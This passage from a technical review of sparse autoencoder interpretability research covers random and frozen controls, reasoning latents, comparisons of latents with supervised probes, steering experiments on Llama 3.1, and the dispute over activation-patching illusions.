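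Letting the directions move even slightly improves the results. In a stricter version of the control, the directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with their starting values, so they could turn by at most 18 degrees. This SAE explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 for editing, compared with 43% and 0.56 when directions drawn in the same way were fully frozen. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore better described as a dictionary trained under a constraint than as a random one. Its results show that an SAE can score well on editing without directions that closely match features, but they do not show that it can do so without learning.

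Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also do most of their learning through small adjustments, which they call lazy training. In one run, the SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, and most directions were still close to where they had started.

The studies of repeated training show that lazy training does not describe every latent. If two latents from different runs each turned towards the same feature as far as the soft-frozen rule allows, their cosine with each other would typically be only about 0.36, below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. About half of the latents for GPT-2 recurred in nearly every run, so their directions must have moved much further than the rule allows. The Gemma dictionaries are several times wider, and latents in wider dictionaries tend to recur less, so lazy training may describe more of them.

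### Transformers that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model instead. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They randomised every weight in some versions and kept the trained token embeddings in others. In a harsher control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input vector each time it appeared.

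To score a label, a language model read snippets with certain tokens marked and judged whether the latent was active on those tokens. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained models. The difference between trained and random versions was clearer in small models.

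An SAE trained on a random network can have latents with good labels because the network still receives real text. Each word has its own embedding, and random layers transform it without erasing the differences between words. The SAE can therefore learn a latent for "lamp" even if the network has learned nothing about lamps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers can preserve sparse structure in their input and may even add to it, but they did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

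They then looked for a measure that does separate the models. For each latent, they took its strongest examples and calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. A latent that is active only on "lamp" scores 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens scores 3. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later latents track more abstract things. In random models it stayed low. The measure isn't enough by itself, because the noise control also had a high spread, with latents that nobody could describe. A wide spread together with a good label is more convincing than either alone.

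Defenders of SAEs mostly accepted the result but blamed the metric. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that latents for single tokens are the easiest to label, since "active on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. The commenter noted that all three example latents from random models in the paper's appendix were for single tokens. They also quoted an earlier control experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, in which the researchers could make little sense of the latents that weren't for single tokens. Another commenter expected good SAEs to find much worse latents in random networks than in real ones, but a third was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than the model.

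The first reply fits Heap and colleagues' own measurements, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones. But anyone who gives this reply accepts their main point, that a high average label score can come from the text alone. The objection to realism about features would be stronger if the same latents also recurred across seeds in random models. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with GPT-2. SAEs trained on a random version again got high label scores, but their latents did not recur across seeds. Recurrence therefore separated the trained model from the random one when label scores did not, although this is a result for one small model. The result may also partly reflect the size of the dictionaries. They had 16,384 latents, while GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so SAEs trained with different seeds could have learned latents for different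 tokens.

### Latents for "reasoning"

Random controls test a whole dictionary, but a researcher usually wants to know whether one label is correct. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested latents that seem to track reasoning. Researchers often find these latents by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model reasons step by step. The two kinds of text also differ in style, so a latent that responds to "wait" or "let's" could be mistaken for one that tracks reasoning.

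Ma and colleagues give a reason to expect a sparsity penalty to cause this. Suppose reasoning text always contains one cue, with strength 1 along its own direction. The rest of the reasoning varies so much that it spreads over 100 other directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 on each. Together, these have as much squared length as the cue. A penalty that subtracts 0.3 from every strength, and sets anything smaller to zero, leaves the cue at 0.7 and removes nearly all the rest. The example assumes that the dictionary already contains exactly these directions, so it illustrates a risk but doesn't show what real SAEs learn.

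Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from web text. They found the words and phrases that activated each latent most, and inserted a few of these words and phrases into ordinary text. They measured the effect as the rise in average activity divided by the typical spread between texts. Across the combinations, between 45% and 90% of the latents responded, counting effects as small as 0.2. In the 14 combinations that the main text reports in detail, between 23% and 66% of the latents showed a large effect, of at least 0.8.

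The latents that did not respond to inserted words went through a harder test. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detected and tried to write counterexamples. A false positive was text without reasoning, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, that activated the latent to more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples. A false negative was a paraphrase of real reasoning that brought the latent below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three of each. It then judged whether the latent was a genuine reasoning latent, and found none among the 248 tested. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

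The word-insertion results are good evidence against many of the labels, because a latent for reasoning should not respond strongly to a few stray words. The figure of 0 out of 248 is harder to interpret because the paper's main text reports no positive control, meaning a latent already known to track its concept, which should pass the same test. Without one, we can't tell whether the test would fail every latent, including good ones. A language model that keeps searching might find three exceptions to any latent, even a useful one that is right 95% of the time. Some false negatives could also come from absorption, as when the "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short".

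Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the latents. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, and accuracy on competition mathematics stayed the same or fell. They describe the changes as minimal or slightly harmful, which understates the largest drop. But strongly amplifying almost any direction can damage a model, so these results are weak evidence about whether the latents represent reasoning. Their conclusion covers only single latents chosen by comparing texts, and they allow that a model could represent reasoning across many latents or in a nonlinear way.

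### Which criteria separate trained from random

Chanin also tested a fully random SAE, whose encoder and directions were both untrained, and set its threshold so that about as many latents were active as in the trained SAE, a public one for Gemma-2-2B.

| | Trained | Directions shuffled | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
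| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Every score fell clearly for the random SAE. This is compatible with the results of Korznikov and colleagues, because their controls still learned something. Label scores and probing can detect that an SAE has learned nothing, but a score means little without a control, because even a random SAE gets a respectable one. Causal editing separates trained dictionaries from fully random ones much better, but it does not separate trained dictionaries from soft-frozen ones. At a later layer of Gemma it was nearly useless, with scores of 0.51 for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.49 to 0.51 for the controls.

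Explained variance clearly separates trained SAEs from those with a fully frozen encoder or decoder. It is much less sensitive to the soft-frozen restriction. On artificial data, it was high even when SAEs had missed nearly every feature.

Recurrence across seeds has the best record so far. It separated the trained GPT-2 from the random one, and a dictionary with independent random directions cannot pass it. The stricter test of whether matched latents have the same effect on the output also did well, since no pair passed in Li's random controls. A mislabeled latent can still pass both tests. For example, a latent for "let's" may recur in every run and have the same effect each time, even if its label is wrong.

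A test that passes a null control can still be a poor measure. One benchmark in Chanin's audit scores how well an SAE can remove a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. The trained SAE scored 0.21 and the random one about zero. But on artificial data, the same benchmark ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Researchers therefore need positive controls as well as null ones.

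A researcher testing a latent labelled "deception" could run a useful null control by repeating the whole search on a model with random weights and counting how many equally convincing candidates turn up. She could then insert words typical of the deceptive examples into honest text. As a positive control, she could run the same tests on a latent with a well-established label, such as one for French text. If the French-text latent also failed, the "deception" latent's failure would be only weak evidence against its label.

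## When a supervised probe and a dictionary disagree about a concept

To check a latent's label, a researcher can train a linear probe for the same concept. The probe learns from labelled examples and the SAE does not, so a match between the latent and the probe supports the label with evidence from outside the dictionary. Often no latent matches the probe. The dictionary may have missed something in the model, but a probe can also detect a concept that the model doesn't represent.

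### Ways to compare a probe with a latent

The simplest comparison uses a single latent as a detector and measures its accuracy. Many papers report the AUC, which is the probability that a random example of the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Researchers can also pick a few latents and train a small probe on their activations, which tests whether the latents together contain the concept.

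Comparing directions takes more care, because each latent has a decoder direction and separate encoder weights that determine when it is active. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats the decoder direction as the learned feature, because weights that detect a signal may also reflect other things. In the toy activation for "lamp", for example, "starts with L" had the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "object" had (1, 0). A detector of L that ignores "object" must be perpendicular to (1, 0), so it points along (0, 1), and its cosine with the correct decoder direction is only 0.8. A probe's weights are therefore easier to compare with encoder weights than with a decoder direction. A decoder direction is more naturally compared with the difference in means, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

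Two detectors can also be equally accurate but wrong about different inputs. To check this, researchers can divide the number of inputs that both detectors flag by the number that at least one of them flags.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same dictionary. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 300 deceptive texts and 300 honest ones. The dictionary has no general deception latent, but it has separate latents for bluffing, flattery and false promises. Each is active at strength 1 on a different 100 of the deceptive texts, and weakly active on 6 honest texts on which the other two are inactive. The three latents' directions are at right angles to each other, and the probe weights them equally.

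| | One latent | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive texts caught | 33% | 100% |
| Accuracy on all 600 texts | 66% | 97% |
| Overlap with the texts the probe flags | 33% | 94% |
| Cosine with the probe's direction | 0.58 | 1 (for their sum) |

Each latent misses two-thirds of the deceptive texts, but 94% of the texts on which it is active are deceptive. This high precision is one clue that the dictionary captures more of deception than a researcher would conclude from looking only for the best single latent. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that such an imbalance between precision and recall usually means that a latent tracks a narrower or broader category than the label, or a neighbouring one.

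### How well latents detect known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, fitted directly to the model's activations.

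They tested whether SAE probes would improve the set of tools a researcher already has, an approach they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Choosing on validation data prevents a researcher from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

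Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE latents to help more when the data were poor, so they tried four harder settings: very few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Validation scores would be misleading in the last two, so for those they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. The latents gave no consistent advantage in any of the four settings. SAE probes that used every token of a text beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, but this fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token.

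This is good evidence that latents add little to a detection toolkit, but weaker evidence that dictionaries lack the concepts. A set of latents can agree closely with a probe and still add nothing. If a probe scored 0.95 and 16 latents scored 0.94, the latents would do worse but would still contain most of what the probe detects.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took the 500 concepts in *AxBench* from the published labels of SAE latents, which seems to give the latents an advantage. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense. Wu and colleagues tested each method at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, and used most of the methods to steer the models towards the concept as well. A language model rated each steered reply for fluency, relevance and use of the concept, and the three ratings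 were combined into a score from 0 to 2.

| | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The latent whose label named the concept did far worse than the probe. But when Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose a latent from the same dictionary, about nine-tenths of the gap disappeared, so most of the disagreement came from the labels rather than from what the dictionary contained. Similarly, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was about the names of researchers. But a word-count method that used nothing from inside the model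 did almost as well as the best latent, so both the latent and the probe may have been detecting words typical of the concept.

The probe was excellent at detection but worse at steering than either latent. This is less surprising given that weights that detect a concept well need not point along the concept's direction. Choosing a latent for its accuracy didn't improve steering either. Better labels may help more. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. On several forums, the matched latents steered about as well as a light form of fine-tuning had in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so their result is little evidence of how well a typical latent steers.

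### Unfamiliar data

A probe has thousands of weights to fit, so it can easily pick up patterns that hold only in its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected a few interpretable latents to generalise better. In 2025 they reported testing this on harmful intent, meaning whether a user is asking for help to do harm. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training), and tested on prompts from other sources with new jailbreaks.

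The result was the opposite of what the team had expected. The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on the new prompts. Single SAE latents could not fit even the training data well. About 20 latents together were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the probe. These and other negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

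The probe had the advantage of being trained on cleaned data. At first, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a latent for question marks separated them from the harmful prompts. Smith and colleagues removed this and other differences in format before training the final probe, which might otherwise have learned them.

Probes do not always generalise so well. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information given. On passages with questions, the best latents in Gemma 2 reached an accuracy of about 80% and a probe reached 90%. On other datasets, including equations with missing values and questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities, latents ranged from almost random to better than the probe. The probe also did badly on the celebrity questions. Each dataset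 had at least one latent with an accuracy above 80%, but a researcher using only the original passages would not necessarily have chosen it.

Heindrich and colleagues also compared the directions of probes and latents. Probes trained on different samples of the passages had very similar directions, but their accuracy on other material varied a lot, so probes with similar directions can still behave differently. The probes were only slightly similar to single latents, and more similar to groups of up to five. Heindrich and colleagues take this as weak evidence that a probe learns a specialised direction made up of more general latents. But a group of latents chosen to predict the same labels would tend to be more similar to the probe anyway.

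Testing a latent on unfamiliar data sometimes shows that its label is too broad. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it was not active on the phrase at all. The latent tracked the English phrase, so the label "living room" was accurate for the training texts but not for the translations.

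### Four readings of a disagreement

Suppose a probe detects a concept well but no single latent does. The concept may be spread over several latents, as in the deception example or when absorption leaves gaps in a general latent. The dictionary may have omitted the concept. The probe may have learned a correlate, such as exaggerated wording. Or the probe may have assembled the concept from parts that the model never combines. For instance, the drawing model has variables for size and furriness. A probe could perfectly detect animals for which the sum of the two is above average, even if no later step adds them.

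Researchers can train a second probe on the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, to find out whether the dictionary dropped the concept. The SAE computes x̂ from the activation x, so x̂ cannot contain information about the concept that x lacks, but it may contain less. Smith and colleagues found that probing x̂ instead of x lowered the AUC for harmful intent by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. Their SAE had therefore lost information that was useful mostly on new prompts.

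The original probe can also be taken apart. If its weights are w, its score before adding the constant is

w · x = w · c + Σ zⱼ (w · dⱼ) + w · (x − x̂),

where zⱼ is the strength of latent j, dⱼ is its direction, and c is the decoder's constant. A researcher can average each term over texts with the concept and texts without it. If a few latents account for most of the difference between the two averages, the information is spread over those latents. If the last term does, it is in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

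To test whether a probe relies on a correlate of the concept, a researcher can balance the data so that the correlate is equally common with and without the concept, then check whether the probe still works. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, applied this kind of control to latents in a model that estimates a neutrino's direction from flashes of light in a detector under the Antarctic ice. One latent separated bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones with an AUC of 0.91. When they compared only events with similar brightness, numbers of light pulses and directions, the AUC fell to 0.79, so these properties explained part of the original score but not all of it.

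Assembly is the hardest reading to test, because the pieces are in the latents and a small probe can combine them as well as a large one can. One approach is to leave one kind of example out of training. In the deception case, a researcher could build a difference-in-means probe from bluffing, flattery and honest texts, leaving out false promises. If the direction for false promises is at right angles to the other two, all 100 false promises score zero and the probe misses them. If the three directions instead share a deception component that makes up half of each one's squared length, false promises score two-thirds as high as bluffing and flattery, which is enough to pass a threshold halfway between those two kinds and the honest texts.

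| | Probe trained on the reconstruction | Probe with the correlate balanced | Probe trained without one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over several latents | Works | Works | Catches the missing kind |
| Dropped by the dictionary | Fails | Works | Catches the missing kind |
| Correlate | May work | Fails | May catch it |
| Assembled by the probe | Works | Works | Misses the missing kind |

Real cases can mix these patterns. A model might also store three kinds of deception along unrelated directions and then treat them alike in a later layer. A probe trained on two of the kinds would miss the third, and only an intervention on the activations could show that the model groups all three together.

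In the neutrino model, several pieces of evidence help narrow the choice. A linear probe distinguished events with large errors in the estimated direction from events with small ones, with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues' checks for this task. The dictionary explained 99.4% of the variance in the activations, so it probably had not dropped much. A classifier that used only five simple properties of each event, such as its total brightness, scored 0.787, so those properties cannot account for the whole result. Nearly 200 latents became less active as events became noisier, most of them only slightly, so the information about errors seems to be spread widely. But the model had learned to estimate directions, not its own errors, and the probe may well have been the first thing to combine that information into an error estimate.

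The choice of layer can also explain a missing latent. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found no latent for depth in the detector at the model's last layer, but one at the second layer had an AUC of 0.986.

A probe and a dictionary may also disagree because the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the dataset's labels. On sentences where the vote and the dataset disagreed, the latent matched the vote more often than a probe trained on the dataset's labels did. The three models might share mistakes, but many of the disputed sentences do look ungrammatical. An SAE is trained without labels, so it can't learn their errors as a probe can. In this case, though,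 logistic regression had also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences, so it would have been enough to raise the suspicion that the labels were wrong.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

A common reply to the negative results is that the experiments test SAEs on the wrong task. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out that a researcher has to name a concept before detecting it or steering towards it, and argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for. For example, a researcher might want to know which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, or which concepts a model represents while it does addition. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, that nobody had thought to test.

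The latent for question marks is a good example, because Smith and colleagues were not looking for a difference in punctuation and doubt that they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues showed that ordinary probes can sometimes reveal such differences too. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent that responded mainly to full stops was one of the best at telling the two apart, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with one. They then ran a logistic regression probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. An SAE still has the advantage of offering many separate candidates instead of a probe's single direction.

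The reply is a convincing account of what SAEs are good for, but it does not make their labels more reliable. A discovered concept is a hypothesis that somebody still has to test, often with a probe. In the neutrino model, some latents seemed to track the direction a neutrino came from, which the researchers had not set out to look for, but none passed the checks. Failing to find a latent for deception is still poor evidence that the model does not represent deception.

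### Whether agreement is independent evidence

Even when a probe and a latent agree, the two methods are not fully independent, because both use the same activations and look for a direction. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. If a concept has no direction of its own, both methods can fail. They can also both pick up something misleading in the data, as they did with punctuation in the ChatGPT texts.

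The probe learns from labels without a sparsity penalty, while the SAE learns with a sparsity penalty but without labels. In Schupbach's terms, agreement between them can therefore rule out the explanation that the sparsity penalty produced the latent, or that the probe merely fitted errors in the labels. Training a second SAE from a different seed could not rule out as much, because both SAEs would share the same training objective.

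This difference is smaller if the researcher uses the labels to choose the latent, but a latent chosen this way can score well by chance. For example, a researcher might score 16,384 latents unrelated to the concept on 144 texts, half of which contain it. If the latents' scores are independent of one another and have no ties, their AUCs would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the best would reach about 0.69. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the chosen latents on new texts. New texts from the same source can still contain the same correlates, so texts from a different source make a better test.

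Even agreement on varied texts may show only that the information is in the input, since probes and SAEs can both find concepts in networks with random weights. Repeating the comparison on such a network would reveal how much agreement to expect from the text alone.

Evidence that doesn't depend on reading a direction gives stronger support. For example, the model spelled "short" correctly when the "starts with S" latent was inactive, and that spelling didn't depend on the probe's training data or the SAE's design.

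## Whether steering and ablation show that the model uses a concept

Probes and latents only read an activation, so a claim that the model uses a concept needs evidence from interventions such as steering and ablation. These experiments can support three different findings: amplifying a direction changes the output, removing its contribution changes the output, and the model relies on that contribution at its ordinary strength. Researchers can easily report one of the first two as the third.

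Suppose a model has two numbers, a and b, that are both 1 for deceptive text and 0 for honest text, and a later step takes the larger of the two. On deceptive text, raising a to 5 changes the result from 1 to 5, but setting a to 0 changes nothing because b is still 1. An experimenter who only tried ablation would wrongly conclude that the model does not use a. Ablation can also make a number seem to represent a concept when it doesn't. If another step multiplies its result by a number c that is 1 on every input, setting c to 0 destroys the answer, even though c carries no information about the text.

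Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, avoids the mistake about c. The experimenter runs the model on one input, stores part of its activation, and inserts it into a run on another input. Patching c has no effect because c is 1 in both runs. Patching also uses only values that the model has produced, whereas steering can raise a number to 5 even if it never exceeds 1 in normal use.

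### Matching claims to causal evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* sorts evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder". Associational evidence shows that two things occur together. Interventional evidence shows what happens, usually on average, when somebody changes one of them. Counterfactual evidence concerns whether a single case would have turned out differently. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. The paper uses a model's refusal of harmful requests as its example.

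| Evidence | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do the activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Interventional | Does replacing the activations change refusal? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
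| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak worked, which change would have caused refusal? | This change would have caused refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

If y is whether the model refuses and h is its activation, a probe can show that p(y | h) differs from p(y). An intervention estimates p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that the experimenter sets the activation to h′ rather than observing it. Probes and label scores therefore provide associational evidence, while steering and ablation usually provide interventional evidence.

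Steering shows that a direction gives people some control over a behaviour, such as honesty. To say that the model has a variable for honesty, a researcher also has to rule out that the direction mixes several concepts or works through a shortcut that the model does not normally take. A patch that changes the output shows that changing the patched component is one way to change the behaviour. Changing other components might work just as well, so the result does not justify calling that component "the mechanism".

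The paper includes a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, but that share depends on how the auditors interpreted verbs such as "encodes". They placed "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, and many researchers may mean something weaker by it, so the audit is better evidence of loose wording than of false results.

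Counterfactual evidence is easier to get for a neural network than for a patient, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit, while a doctor cannot both give and withhold a drug at the same moment. The difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed in the edited run. When an ablation removes one component, later components that are normally inactive may compensate for it. Whether the model's answer would have been different without the component therefore depends on whether the experimenter lets later components compensate.

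### Steering in Llama 3.1

In 2024 Anthropic used steering as evidence for its labels of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs for all 32 layers, with 32,768 latents each.

The basic results held up. A layer-18 latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was more active on sentences more closely related to coffee. Amplifying it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink, and suppressing it removed coffee from a description of a Swedish breakfast. Steering also worked with some more abstract latents, including ones for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists. But the right strength varied between latents, and stronger steering did not always bring the output closer to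 the label.

| Label and layer | Start of the text | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms, 18 | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee at strength 2 |
| Tennis, 16 | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health, 15 | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee at 5, tea and then coffee at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics, 18 | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

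The effect of steering also depended on the layer. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers tended to have little effect. Three latents, in layers 6, 19 and 29, had the same label, "references to coffee", but affected the output differently.

Some labels also failed in particular contexts. The layer-29 "coffee" latent responded to the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another latent, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responded to exposure in photography, and suppressing it removed the word from a text about camera settings. In both cases the steering results agreed with the inputs that activated the latent, and together they showed what was wrong with the label. So steering can help correct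 a label even when it can't establish that the model uses the concept.

Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to show that problems exist, so they don't show how common the problems are. Each example is also a single continuation of 70 tokens, generated with the same random seed. Any small disturbance might cause the same switch from baseball to soccer. One could test this by steering with random vectors of the same size and comparing the results over many prompts.

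Ronge and colleagues conclude that safety work should focus more on predicting the effects of an intervention than on what a feature represents. They compare this to approving a drug based on patient trials without understanding every pathway in the body. This is a sensible standard for a tool used to control a model, but meeting it does not show whether the model uses the concept when nobody is steering it.

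### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Even a patch that uses only ordinary values can have an effect that the model never produces by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can arise when the experimenter patches only one direction of an activation. If v is a direction of length 1, patching input A into input B along v gives

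h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v,

where h_A and h_B are the two activations.

Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first number is causally disconnected because it does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5.

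| What the experimenter patches | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch seems to work perfectly. The first number differs between the runs, and patching along the diagonal direction adds half of that difference to the second number. The second number then affects the output, which it never does in ordinary operation.

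Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that components in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later components use this signal to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal in the MLP of layer 8, which seemed to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

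*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find directions whose patches change the output as a hypothesis predicts. One study searched with this method, then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much the log-odds in favour of the correct name fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the log-odds favour the wrong name on average.

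| Patch | Fall in log-odds | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while patching the whole MLP slightly favoured the correct name. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that cannot influence the output. If the direction normally carried the signal, removing that part should have made little difference, as it did in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common because the weights that follow an MLP in GPT-2 Small turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on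 the output.

### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such cases will be common but deny that they are illusions. Activations naturally vary in some directions that later steps ignore, and a faithful direction may partly overlap with those. Wu and colleagues argue that checking for a disconnected part can therefore reject good explanations.

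Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the input. Its direction is (0, 0, 1). The output ignores the part (0, −0.4, 0.8), because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction fails the check. They get 1.8 because they leave the remainder at its reduced length. If they rescaled it to length 1, as the formula for a patch requires, the output would be 5 and the faithful direction would pass. But the diagonal direction would then pass too, because its remainder points the same way. The check can't distinguish the two directions in this network with either calculation.

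Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden numbers can make the diagonal direction look like the faithful one. They think real models are different because a similar rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that an MLP contains two real signals that cancel each other out, because this would have to be true of nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating components.

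Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that log-odds can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is less of a concern here because GPT-2 began with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. A 46.7% fall in log-odds would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect even if the answer stays the same.

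Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that change a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. Each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts, and almost any model has some direction that produces one chosen answer. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting a direction to many examples and testing it on others.

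The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues also found a direction that changed about 70% of answers. For the MLP, the comparison with the whole component is the best reason to doubt that the model ordinarily uses the direction. A dormant pathway cannot explain answers that the model gives without intervention, though it may be useful for steering the model.

### When the translation does the work

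Causal abstraction extends patching from one concept to a whole algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on one match interventions on the other. For example, a network might receive two pairs of items and have to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

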